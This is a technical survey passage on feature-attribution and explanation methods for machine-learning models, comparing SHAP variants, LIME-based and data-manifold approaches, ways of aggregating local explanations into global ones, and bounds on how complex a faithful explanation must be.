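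Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations in the first place, and wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" the software by bringing it closer to conditional expectations.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem with a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The data covered 442 patients and ten features, and training had set the coefficients of seven features to zero. The conditional method still gave those seven features non-zero scores. If a rule forbade using one of them, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had used it.

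Conditional values are also hard to estimate. With continuous measurements, a patient's exact blood pressure may occur only once in the data. Conditioning on it then leaves just that patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. One can instead average over patients with similar values, but the scores changed when Sundararajan and Najmi increased the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

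The fairness example can also support the other side. Suppose x₂ is a protected characteristic, x₁ is a perfect stand-in for it, and the model computes its output from x₁ alone. Frye and colleagues would say that marginal SHAP hides the model's dependence on the protected characteristic, since its decisions follow x₂ exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi would object that conditional SHAP gives x₂ credit for the output even though x₂ is not part of the computation. Both descriptions are accurate, and more data would not settle which is better, because the two sides disagree about what it means for a model to use a feature.

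### Which question the explanation should answer

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors that normally agree, and an engineer wants to know what happens if the second one breaks. Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the failure will affect g but not f = x₁. The off-manifold inputs matter in this case because a broken sensor would produce them. But a doctor who wants to know which of two measurements is informative about a disease needs the conditional answer, which is that either one is enough.

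Someone who wants to change a real-world outcome may need an explanation that accounts for cause and effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that both marginal and conditional SHAP ignore the direction of causation. Marginal sampling leaves out indirect effects, because fixing a cause does not change the features it influences. With conditional sampling, observing an effect changes our estimate of its cause, and the effect gets credit for that change.

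The DAG-SHAP method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It switches on the arrows one at a time, always those into a feature before those out of it, and records how much each arrow changes the expected output. A feature's score is the sum of the changes from its outgoing arrows.

Suppose education raises salary, and a lending model uses only salary. Both are measured as differences from their averages, and salary equals education plus an independent amount that averages zero. For an applicant who is 2 above average on both, the three methods give three different answers.

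| Method | Credit for education | Credit for salary |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| DAG-SHAP | 2 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to salary, the only feature the model uses. Conditional SHAP splits the credit between salary and education because either one is enough to predict the output. DAG-SHAP gives all the credit to education because this applicant's salary is exactly what we would expect from their education.

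DAG-SHAP requires the correct causal diagram, and correlations alone usually don't determine the direction of its arrows. Janzing and colleagues could also reply that DAG-SHAP explains how the applicant came to have that salary, which is a fact about the world rather than part of the lending model's computation.

### Methods that stay close to the data

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional values when exact matches are rare. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features realistically. The other trains a network to predict the original model's output directly from an incomplete input. They scored each method by the average squared difference between its estimate from an incomplete input and the original model's output on the complete input.

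| Dataset | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error can't reach zero, because an incomplete input doesn't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the lowest possible error was 0.0436, and direct prediction came very close to it. Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative method, but it has to be retrained for every model to be explained. Marginal sampling was bound to do worse by this measure, because the true conditional value has the lowest possible error, so the table isn't evidence against marginal sampling itself.

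LIME can be modified by changing how it makes the perturbed copies. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) began by testing this on two noisy crescents of points, with a random forest as the model. They drew samples evenly from a small square around each of 50 points, then gradually reshaped the samples to resemble the real data. As the samples became more realistic, the surrogate came closer to one fitted on samples from the true distribution.

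Nobody can sample from the true distribution of photographs, so Kleinlein and colleagues blurred patches, added noise or changed the contrast instead of painting the patches a uniform colour. They also weighted each altered copy by a measure of how similar it looks to the original in people's eyes. For a photograph of a lighthouse, this made the explanation more robust to blurring than standard LIME's. But a lightly blurred patch still contains much of its original information, so the test no longer shows what happens when the patch is missing. Kleinlein and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger distortion hides more of the patch but also makes the picture less natural.

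Another approach is to run the model only on existing data. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) presents SLISE, which looks for a linear formula that passes exactly through the prediction to be explained and matches the model, within a chosen tolerance, on as many other real inputs as possible. SLISE ignores inputs outside the tolerance, so a few badly fitting ones can't distort the formula. The share of inputs within the tolerance gives the explanation's coverage.

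Finding the best such formula is NP-hard, so SLISE solves an easier, smoothed version of the problem and gradually sharpens it. Björklund and colleagues applied it to a film review that a classifier had wrongly judged negative. The review contained the phrase "not bad", and SLISE gave "bad" a negative weight, which suggests the classifier failed to connect "bad" with "not".

Using real data doesn't remove the ambiguity between correlated features. If x₁ = x₂ in every record, the formulas x₁, x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ all match the model f perfectly. SLISE can choose between them only through its penalties on large coefficients. Björklund and colleagues note that one common penalty tends to favour a single feature from a correlated group, while another spreads the weight evenly. The coefficients therefore depend partly on the choice of penalty, even though every input is realistic.

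Anders and colleagues split the gradient into tangent and normal parts, as Bordt and colleagues do with attributions, and keep only the tangent part. In the example with duplicated measurements, f and g then have the same explanation, (½, ½). For real data, one first has to estimate the tangent directions. If there are enough similar inputs, one can fit a flat surface to an input's nearest neighbours and project the gradient onto it. This worked for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

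Because a set of small colour photographs was too sparse for that method, Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder, found which changes to its compressed numbers altered the reconstructed image most, and used those as tangent directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations were less noisy than ordinary gradients, and were similar for models that behaved alike on the data. They describe the same procedure for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. The projection shares a drawback with conditional SHAP, because for f = x₁ it gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

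Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same principle to scoring explanations, arguing that a model's off-manifold behaviour should not affect the score. Their measure, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real inputs most similar to x on those features. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for x. AXE detected every explanation from models built to mislead explanation methods. When features are duplicated, though, AXE can't show which one the model uses. For f = x₁, an explanation that names only x₂ would get a perfect score, because records with a similar x₂ also have a similar x₁.

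### The price of a second model

Most of these remedies need a model of the data, such as a generative model, an autoencoder or a measure of how natural an image looks. If that model is wrong, the explanation can be wrong too, and the scores don't show whether the error came from the data model or the network being explained.

Even a small error in the estimated tangent direction can change the sign of the projected slope. For g with c = 10, the gradient is (11, −10), and its slope along the true tangent direction, at 45 degrees, is 0.71. If an autoencoder estimates that direction as 40 degrees, the projected slope is 2.00. At 50 degrees, it is −0.59, which has the wrong sign. A five-degree error has this large an effect because the normal part of the gradient is 21 times as long as the tangent part, and the projection then includes some of the normal part. Projection is therefore least reliable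 for models with large off-manifold slopes, where it is most needed.

A simpler option is to score correlated features as a group. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as a single feature in the record where both are 4, marginal and conditional SHAP both give the pair a credit of 4, for f and for g. The two versions agree whenever the groups are independent of each other, so this method needs no generative model. The group score doesn't show which member of the pair the model uses, but for real inputs that doesn't affect the output. Grouping works for a table with a few overlapping columns, but in a photograph nearly every patch is correlated with the rest, and a group large enough to be independent could be the whole picture.

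## What happens when local explanations are combined into a global one?

Grouping correlated features makes a single explanation easier to interpret. But a network that scores thousands of loan applications still needs thousands of explanations, which is too many for anyone to read. Researchers have tried averaging them, picking a few typical ones, sorting them into clusters, adding up local slopes, and keeping a few local models that also fit other inputs. These summaries often leave out why the local explanations differed.

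### Averages can cancel

Take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · sign(x₂), where sign(x₂) is 1 if x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the value of x₁. The slope in x₁ is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The average slope is 0, which suggests that x₁ has no effect. The average absolute slope is 1, which shows that x₁ matters but not in which direction. Away from the jump at x₂ = 0, the slope in x₂ is always 0, so both averages are 0 for x₂, although x₂ determines whether increasing x₁ raises or lowers the output.

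Two local models and a rule for choosing between them are exact:

f = x₁ if x₂ > 0, and f = −x₁ if x₂ < 0.

A histogram of the slopes would have one spike at −1 and another at 1. A reader could see from it that the average mixes two kinds of behaviour, but not that x₂ separates them. If x₂ were positive for three quarters of the inputs, the average slope would be 0.5, which is not the slope at any input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the term "phantom populations" for averages that describe no actual subgroup.

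SHAP scores have a related problem. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₁ averages 0, knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, and only the two together determine it. SHAP therefore splits the output equally, giving each feature 1.5 at (3, 1) and −1.5 at (3, −1). The scores add up correctly, but they look the same as those of a model in which each feature contributes separately. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) makes the general point that additive explanations tend to absorb interactions into the scores of single features.

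Averaging also hides differences between images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. In the average of the heat maps, the most important region is the centre of the picture.

### Picking representative cases

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid averaging by showing the user a few complete explanations. Their method, SP-LIME, starts from the number of explanations that a person is willing to read. It runs LIME on every input and puts the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each word. The importance of word j is the square root of its column total,

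Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).

The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Each word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words as the first adds no value.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME picks explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance. A general theorem guarantees that this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The theorem applies because an explanation never adds more importance to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set.

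Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). People without expertise in machine learning saw six explanations from each classifier and judged which would work better in the real world. They were right more often when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. This is good evidence that a few varied examples help people find suspicious words, but it doesn't show that six explanations describe how the classifier treats the other posts.

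Ribeiro and colleagues call the total importance of the words in the chosen explanations "coverage", but it doesn't measure the share of inputs those explanations fit. SP-LIME also ignores the sign of each weight, because it uses absolute values. For the function x₁ · sign(x₂), LIME with a narrow enough neighbourhood gives x₁ a weight of 1 at some inputs and −1 at others, and SP-LIME treats these explanations as identical. Once it has picked one, the opposite one adds nothing to coverage, so the user may never see that the effect reverses.

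### Clustering explanations

Local explanations can be combined by clustering similar ones together. Lapuschkin and colleagues do this for images with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). For each image, SpRAy computes a heat map by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. It then shrinks the heat maps to a common size and measures how similar they are. Spectral clustering computes eigenvalues from these similarities, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups. A person then looks at each group and works out what its heat maps have in common.

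Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, not a deep network, that was good at recognising horses. SpRAy found four groups of heat maps. One highlighted horses and riders, and another wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a photographer's source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse, which confirmed that the tag affected the decision.

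SpRAy revealed that a deep network recognised some aeroplane pictures partly by the padding added at their edges to make them square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Finding such groups is harder when nobody knows what to look for. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to find pictures in which a misleading cue, such as a watermark, was present or absent. In most of their datasets, the smallest groups had only eight training pictures. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvalues and clustering algorithms, and sometimes sorted the pictures by hand.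 Some datasets gave usable clusters only after extensive tuning. They doubt that someone unaware of the cue could have found the same clusters.

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, developed a clustering method for tables called GAM (global attribution mapping). It takes the absolute value of each feature's score and divides by the total, so that every explanation becomes a list of percentages. It then compares how two explanations rank the features. One of its two distance measures is

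distance(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ · aⱼbⱼ,

where a and b are the two lists of percentages, and the sum runs over all pairs of features i and j that the lists rank in opposite orders. The other measure uses the squared differences between ranks, again weighted by aᵢbᵢ, and is faster when there are many features.

The clustering algorithm, K-medoids, starts with K randomly chosen explanations as centres. It assigns every explanation to the nearest centre, then replaces each centre with the member of its group that has the smallest total distance to the others. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The final centres form the global explanation, and GAM reports how many inputs belong to each. To choose K, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the silhouette score, which compares how similar explanations are within and between groups.

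The first test of GAM used artificial data with two features, A and B. For some records only A predicted the class, and for the rest only B did. A small network learned the task with 99% accuracy, and GAM clustered LIME explanations of 2,000 test records.

| Share of records where A is predictive | Group size | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 953 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1,047 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
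| 75% | 1,436 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 564 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The group sizes are close to the correct 1,000 and 1,000 in the first case and 1,500 and 500 in the second. But when Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with integrated gradients in the first case, they got groups of 610 and 1,390. The sizes also varied greatly with the baseline. The share of inputs in each group therefore depends on the local method as well as on the network.

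The distance measure can also give a smaller distance for nearly opposite explanations than for nearly identical ones. The distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is only 0.003, while the distance between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is 0.06, about twenty times as large. This happens because the products aᵢbᵢ are small whenever a feature matters in only one of the explanations. The other distance measure has the same problem, with values of 0.11 and 0.50 for the same pairs.

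GAM found three groups in a mushroom dataset with 23 features, whichever of three local methods supplied the scores. On average, seven of the ten most important features matched those of a separate tree-based model. In a user test on credit applications, Ibrahim and colleagues added three noise features to seven real ones and hid all the feature names. When they asked 55 people to remove the three least important features, people picked the noise in 94% of cases. In a second survey, they asked 55 credit-modelling practitioners whether GAM or SP-LIME gave the more intuitive explanation. GAM, SP-LIME and "no preference" received nearly equal support.

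None of these tests measures fidelity. GAM assigns every input to a group, so its coverage is always 100%, even when a group's centre describes some members poorly. The centres can't be scored against the network's outputs either, because they are lists of percentages, which can't be used to predict an output. The percentages also omit the sign of each slope. For x₁ · sign(x₂), every slope-based explanation becomes 100% for x₁ and 0% for x₂, so GAM would find one group, while clustering the signed slopes would correctly give two.

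### Adding up local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots average the slopes separately at each value of a feature. Apley (2016) proposed them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* as an alternative to partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot fixes x₁ at some value, fills in the other features from all the records, and shows the average output. Like marginal SHAP, it uses many unrealistic inputs if the features are correlated. Averaging the output over only records with a similar x₁ avoids such inputs, but mixes the effect of x₁ with the effects of features correlated with it.

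ALE also uses only records with a similar x₁, but averages slopes instead of outputs:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant,

where z runs from the smallest value in the data up to x₁. In practice, one divides the range of x₁ into intervals. For each record in an interval, one runs the model with x₁ at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged. One then averages the differences within each interval and adds up these averages from left to right. For f = x₁ + x₂², both runs contain the same x₂², so it cancels, and the plot shows the correct straight line for x₁.

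Apley tested this on 200 records scattered closely around the line x₁ = x₂, with outcomes equal to x₁ + x₂² plus noise. Over 50 repetitions with new data and a newly trained neural network, the ALE curves were always close to the true line and parabola. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs less computation, with only two runs of the model per record instead of the 50 needed for a partial dependence plot with 50 points.

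ALE avoids large steps away from the data, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of slopes normal to the data manifold. For the duplicated measurement (x₁ = x₂) and the model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), the ALE slopes are 11 and −10, the same as the gradient.

Effects can also still cancel in ALE. For x₁ · sign(x₂), the average slope is 0 at every value of x₁, so the ALE curve is flat. If x₂ is correlated with x₁, the curve can have a misleading shape. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average slope at x₁ = z is ρz, which integrates to the parabola ½ρ(x₁² − 1). (Apley omits the ½, but the integral requires it.) But f is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂.

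Apley warns against interpreting single-feature effects on their own when interactions are strong, and defines a second type of ALE plot for pairs of features. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₁ averages 0, the plot for this pair recovers x₁ · sign(x₂) exactly. But an interaction between three features, such as x₁ · sign(x₂) · sign(x₃), can leave every single-feature and pair plot flat. Apley's census example has 12 features, which gives 66 pairs and 220 triples.

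### Keeping a few reusable models

A local surrogate fitted at one input often works for others too, so *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) replaces hundreds of local surrogates with a few. These few can predict outputs, unlike GAM's lists of percentages, so one can measure their fidelity.

ExplainReduce starts with a large set of local surrogates, 500 by default, from LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or another method. It tests every surrogate on every input in the dataset and records the errors in a table. For a chosen set S of surrogates and an error tolerance ε, the coverage is

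C(S) = share of inputs x for which ℓ(g(x), f(x)) ≤ ε for at least one g in S,

where ℓ is squared error for numerical outputs and a similar measure for class probabilities. The user decides how many surrogates to keep, and the method selects them in one of three ways:

- Max Coverage makes C(S) as large as possible.
- Min Loss minimises the average error when each input uses the surrogate that fits it best.
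- Balanced gives equal weight to coverage and to the reduction in error.

All three add one surrogate at a time, always the one that improves the score most, and have the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME. For Min Loss, the guarantee applies to the reduction in error from a starting value. This greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose surrogate A fits inputs 2 to 5, B fits 1 to 3, and C fits 4 to 6. If we can keep two, the greedy method picks A first and covers only five inputs, while B and C together would cover all six.

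In practice, the greedy choice was much closer to the best one than the guarantee requires. Seppäläinen and colleagues reduced 100 LIME explanations to five on each of four datasets. Average coverage of the training inputs ranged across the datasets from 78% to 86% with greedy selection, and from 80% to 87% with the best possible sets of five. Individual results had a spread of about 17 percentage points around these averages.

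The main experiments used 12 datasets and several kinds of model, including neural networks. On many of them, five surrogates predicted the model's outputs for unseen inputs about as well as all 500, and adding more than five brought little improvement. Five sometimes did better than 500, probably because a surrogate fitted around one input may overfit its small neighbourhood, while the selection favours surrogates that work for many inputs.

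Seppäläinen and colleagues also applied the method to a random forest that, in simulated particle collisions, distinguished jets of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Four surrogates gave a description consistent with the physics, for example that wider jets were more likely to come from gluons.

Local surrogates were not always more accurate than a single global formula. For a neural network trained on the Adult census data, one linear formula for the whole dataset covered only about 60% of the inputs. The local surrogates had higher coverage and a lower error on the training data. But on unseen inputs, the single formula had a lower average error than even the full set of local surrogates. One likely reason is that it is hard to choose the right surrogate for a new input.

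### Where two local models overlap

Two local models can both be accurate where their patches meet and still give opposite explanations. If each is within e of f at every point of the overlap, they differ from each other by at most 2e. For straight lines over an overlap of width w, the difference can go from −2e at one end to 2e at the other. Their slopes can therefore differ by

4e/w.

If two local linear models are each within e = 0.05 of f on an overlap of width w = 0.1, their slopes can differ by as much as 2. Suppose the overlap runs from x = 0 to x = 0.1 and f is 0 throughout it. The lines g₁ = x − 0.05 and g₂ = 0.05 − x are both within 0.05 of f, but g₁ has a slope of 1 and g₂ a slope of −1, although the feature has no effect on f there. A person whose record lies in the overlap could be told that the feature raises their score or that it lowers it, depending on which model is used.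 A fidelity test would not reveal the conflict. To guarantee that the slopes are within 0.1 of each other, the errors would have to be below 0.0025.

The problem is worse in directions normal to the data manifold, because the overlap cannot be wider than the data's spread in that direction. If two copies of a feature differ by only about 0.01 because of measurement error, the slopes along that difference can disagree by 20 with the same e.

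Blending the models removes the jump in predictions but not the conflict. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes a combination of the form

g(x) = Σ wₖ(x) gₖ(x),

where the weights wₖ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. In the example, let the weight on g₁ fall steadily from 1 to 0 across the overlap while the weight on g₂ rises from 0 to 1. The result is g = −20(x − 0.05)², which is still within 0.05 of f. Its slope, however, falls from 2 at the left edge to −2 at the right, so at the edges it is twice as steep as either line. The extra steepness comes from the changing weights, which do not appear in either model's list of coefficients.

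### The assignment rule is part of the explanation

The exact description of x₁ · sign(x₂) has two formulas, x₁ and −x₁, and a rule for when each applies. x₂ appears only in the rule, so a reader who sees just the formulas will miss its effect. The explanation's complexity therefore has to include the rule's complexity. OpenBox gives its rule as a list of inequalities, which can be far longer than the formula it accompanies.

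A rule that uses the network's output to choose among local models can hide how little those models explain. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the local models are the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every output is within 0.1 of one of them, so with that tolerance their coverage is 100%. But the constants give no information about how any feature affects the output, and choosing the right one requires already knowing the output.

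ExplainReduce assigns a surrogate to each known input by comparing each surrogate's prediction with the network's output. Its coverage figures therefore measure how often a good surrogate is available, not how often a reader could identify it. For unseen inputs, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the surrogate assigned to the nearest training record. They acknowledge that this has obvious limitations, although it worked reasonably well in their tests.

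The training record nearest to a new input can be on the other side of a boundary. For the function x₁ · sign(x₂), suppose the new input is (3, 0.1) and the two closest training records are (3, −0.1) and (3.5, 0.1). The input gets the formula of the nearer record, (3, −0.1), which is −x₁, so the prediction is −3 instead of 3. Each formula is exact on its own side of the boundary, so the error comes entirely from using the wrong formula for this input.

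Results on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, may partly reflect this problem. With five LIME surrogates, the average error was 0.48 to 0.59 on the training data, depending on the selection method, but 1.14 to 1.19 on unseen molecules. Some of the increase may be ordinary overfitting. Comparing the nearest-record rule with the best possible assignment on the same unseen molecules would show how much of it is due to the rule.

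A readable rule has to name the features that separate the patches. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) evaluates a set of features by how consistently the model behaves among inputs that share the same values of those features. In its loan example, income alone may explain one applicant's result, but explaining the results across all applicants may require both income and debt. According to the paper, a set chosen from sparse data can also miss interactions that appear only in data covering a large part of the input space. Similarly, if a dataset contained only positive values of x₂, the single formula x₁ would fit perfectly, and there would be no sign of a second patch in the data.

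Even local explanations that state when they apply can conflict. Some are rules, such as "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny the loan". When several rules applied to the same input, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the most accurate one. Anyone merging circuits found on different prompts must also specify which circuit applies to a new prompt.

### Inputs that no local model fits

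At 78% to 86% coverage, 14% to 22% of the training inputs have no surrogate within the tolerance. ExplainReduce still assigns each of these inputs to the surrogate with the smallest error, and the nearest-record rule always returns a surrogate for a new input. GAM also puts every explanation in a group. Unless the software flags the poor fits, a user can't tell them from the good ones.

The uncovered inputs may also have something in common. Suppose 5% of loan applicants have unusual records that need their own local model. If the user asks for only five local models, and five others each add more than 5 percentage points of coverage, a method that maximises coverage will leave out all of these applicants, and coverage could still be 95%. Reporting coverage separately for each known group would reveal the gap, though not for groups nobody has thought to check.

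Raising the tolerance increases coverage without improving any surrogate, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the tolerance. Adding surrogates can cover more inputs but makes the explanation longer, and a function like the ten-layer sawtooth would need 1,024. One can also leave some inputs without a global explanation. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating a new input as a possible outlier if no surrogate fits it, or if the best-fitting one differs from those that fit similar inputs. This check requires running the network on the new input, and one can then fit a new local explanation there.

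## How simple can a faithful global explanation be?

A few reusable local models leave some inputs uncovered. Covering the whole data manifold takes more of them, and for a smooth function one can estimate how many.

### Counting the patches

Suppose the second derivative of f, which measures how fast its slope changes, never exceeds M in size in any direction. We explain f near a point by its tangent plane, the linear formula with the same value and slope as f at that point. At a distance t from the point, the slope of f differs from the plane's by at most Mt. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives an error of at most

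Mr²/2.

With M = 8 and a tolerance of 0.01, r is 0.05. Each patch is then 0.1 wide, so ten patches cover one feature that runs from 0 to 1. Two such features need a grid of 100 patches, and ten features need 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For m dimensions and a tolerance ε, the number of patches is about

(M/8ε)^(m/2).

Cutting the tolerance to a quarter doubles the number of patches along every dimension, which in ten dimensions multiplies the total by 1,024. The formula leaves out a factor that depends on the dimension. The corners of a square patch 0.1 wide are 0.07 from its centre, farther than the permitted 0.05, so the patches have to be smaller. With this correction, the count is 225 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in ten.

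The exponent depends on the dimension of the data manifold and not on the number of pixels, because only places with data need patches. If a curve of length 1 winds through a space of 150,528 dimensions, ten tangent planes centred along it are enough, since every point on the curve is then within 0.05 of a centre. A surface of area 1 needs about 100, and each further dimension multiplies the number by about ten. Extra pixels only make each patch's formula longer. Even so, the dimension estimates by Pope and colleagues imply 10⁷ to 10¹³ patches for handwritten digits and 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ for ImageNet photographs, if M, the tolerance and the size of the manifold are as in the example.

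So many patches would also be hard to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs, the model's decisions and the local explanations. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier for that region, so the auditor needs several sampled inputs in the same region to test it. They prove that the sample must grow as the regions' share of the data shrinks, and in high dimensions that share is often exponentially small. If ten billion patches held equal shares of the data, a sample of a million inputs would miss at least 99.99% of them.

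### Functions that need fewer patches

The patch count is an upper bound, and many functions need far fewer. A linear function needs one patch in any number of dimensions. If f depends on only two of ten features, 100 patches are enough. If f is a sum of ten curves, one for each feature, approximating each curve separately to within 0.001 takes 32 straight pieces per curve, or 320 in all, instead of ten billion patches. The ten-layer sawtooth has 1,024 linear pieces but can be described in a few words.

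Without a limit on M, however, no number of patches is guaranteed to be enough. (ReLU networks have kinks, so for them one counts linear regions instead.) *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves a related result about gradients. If a user knows only that f is differentiable and that its slope stays below some limit, then seeing the gradients at any finite number of inputs teaches the user nothing about the outputs on a random sample beyond what the user could learn from the predictions at those inputs. This is because one can change f in a tiny neighbourhood of each explained input to give it any permitted gradient there, without affecting the outputs on the sample. A limit on how fast the slope can change, as in the patch count, rules out such changes. The theorem covers only what a user can rule out with certainty, and leaves open whether many explanations could make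 some functions very unlikely.

### Explanations as short programs

A list of patches is only one way to describe a function. Rao allows any computer program as an explanation. With K(g) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g, two functions describe the trade-off between complexity and error:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k,

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some g has an error of at most δ.

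Rao's lemma about local and global fits doesn't show how complexity grows. Rao intends several other theorems to show this, but some need stronger assumptions than the ones Rao states.

According to one theorem, a perfect explanation is as complex as the model, so κ_f(0) = K(f). This is true if the explanation has to match the model on every possible input, but it can fail if the explanation only has to match on a thin data manifold. On the unit circle, x is a perfect explanation of x + 5(x² + y² − 1). Replacing the 5 with a million-digit random number makes the model far more complex, but x is still a perfect explanation on the circle.

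Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. But they may differ on only one, and for numerical outputs the difference can be tiny, as when a weight is rounded from 0.5000001 to 0.5. Rao uses this theorem to argue that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That conclusion doesn't follow, because for numerical outputs the theorem sets no minimum error above zero.

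The main scaling result is for functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that never change by more than L per unit of distance. Dividing the cube into small cells and storing one value for each gives

κ_f(δ) = O((L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ)).

This is the patch count with flat patches instead of tilted ones. Rao concludes that complexity grows exponentially with the dimension, but the formula is only an upper bound. Rao also gives a lower bound, an error of at least the order of L/2^(k/d), but this is false for a constant function, which has a short, exact explanation in any dimension. Even if the lower bound were true, it would require only about d log₂(L/δ) bits. For d = 10 and L/δ = 100, that is 66 bits, while (L/δ)ᵈ is 10²⁰.

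A counting argument shows that some functions need explanations whose length is exponential in the dimension. If we divide the cube into N cells and give f a bump in each, pointing up or down and slightly higher than δ, there are 2ᴺ possible functions. Any two of them differ by more than 2δ somewhere, so no explanation can be within δ of both. Fewer than 2ᴺ programs are shorter than N bits, so at least one of the functions needs an explanation of at least N bits. A bump of height δ and slope L is 2δ/L wide. With L/δ = 100, nearly 50 bumps fit along each side, and in ten dimensions N is almost 10¹⁷. The argument doesn't show whether trained networks resemble these functions.

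For local explanations in a ball of radius r, Rao claims a complexity of only O(log(Lr/δ)). The proof works for r up to δ/L. In a ball that small, f is constant to within the tolerance, so a single number is enough to explain it, without mentioning any feature. For larger balls, Rao divides the ball into small regions but doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each. One could fill a large ball with bumps, as with the cube, so the logarithmic formula can't hold for every function and every radius.

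Rao's result on the data distribution agrees with the patch count. It replaces d in the exponent with the box-counting dimension of the data, which measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover the data grows as the boxes shrink. For data with 1,000 features on a 10-dimensional manifold, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. The proof assumes that f has a limited slope, which rules out yes-or-no outputs that jump at a boundary. If measurement error spreads the data slightly in all 1,000 directions, the dimension is 1,000 again because the definition uses ever smaller boxes, but the lower exponent still applies to boxes larger than the noise.

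Random functions, the opposite extreme from smooth ones, assign yes or no by coin toss to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n binary features. Rao states that almost any explanation shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof supports this only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, and a standard result on lossy compression shows that the claim is false just above that length. Even under the corrected limit, an explanation for 20 features needs about 24 kilobytes to be right on more than three quarters of the inputs.

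### Gaps in the data

The complexity of an explanation can also depend on how close the data come to the decision boundary. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier if every test in the tree comes from a fixed, simple family.

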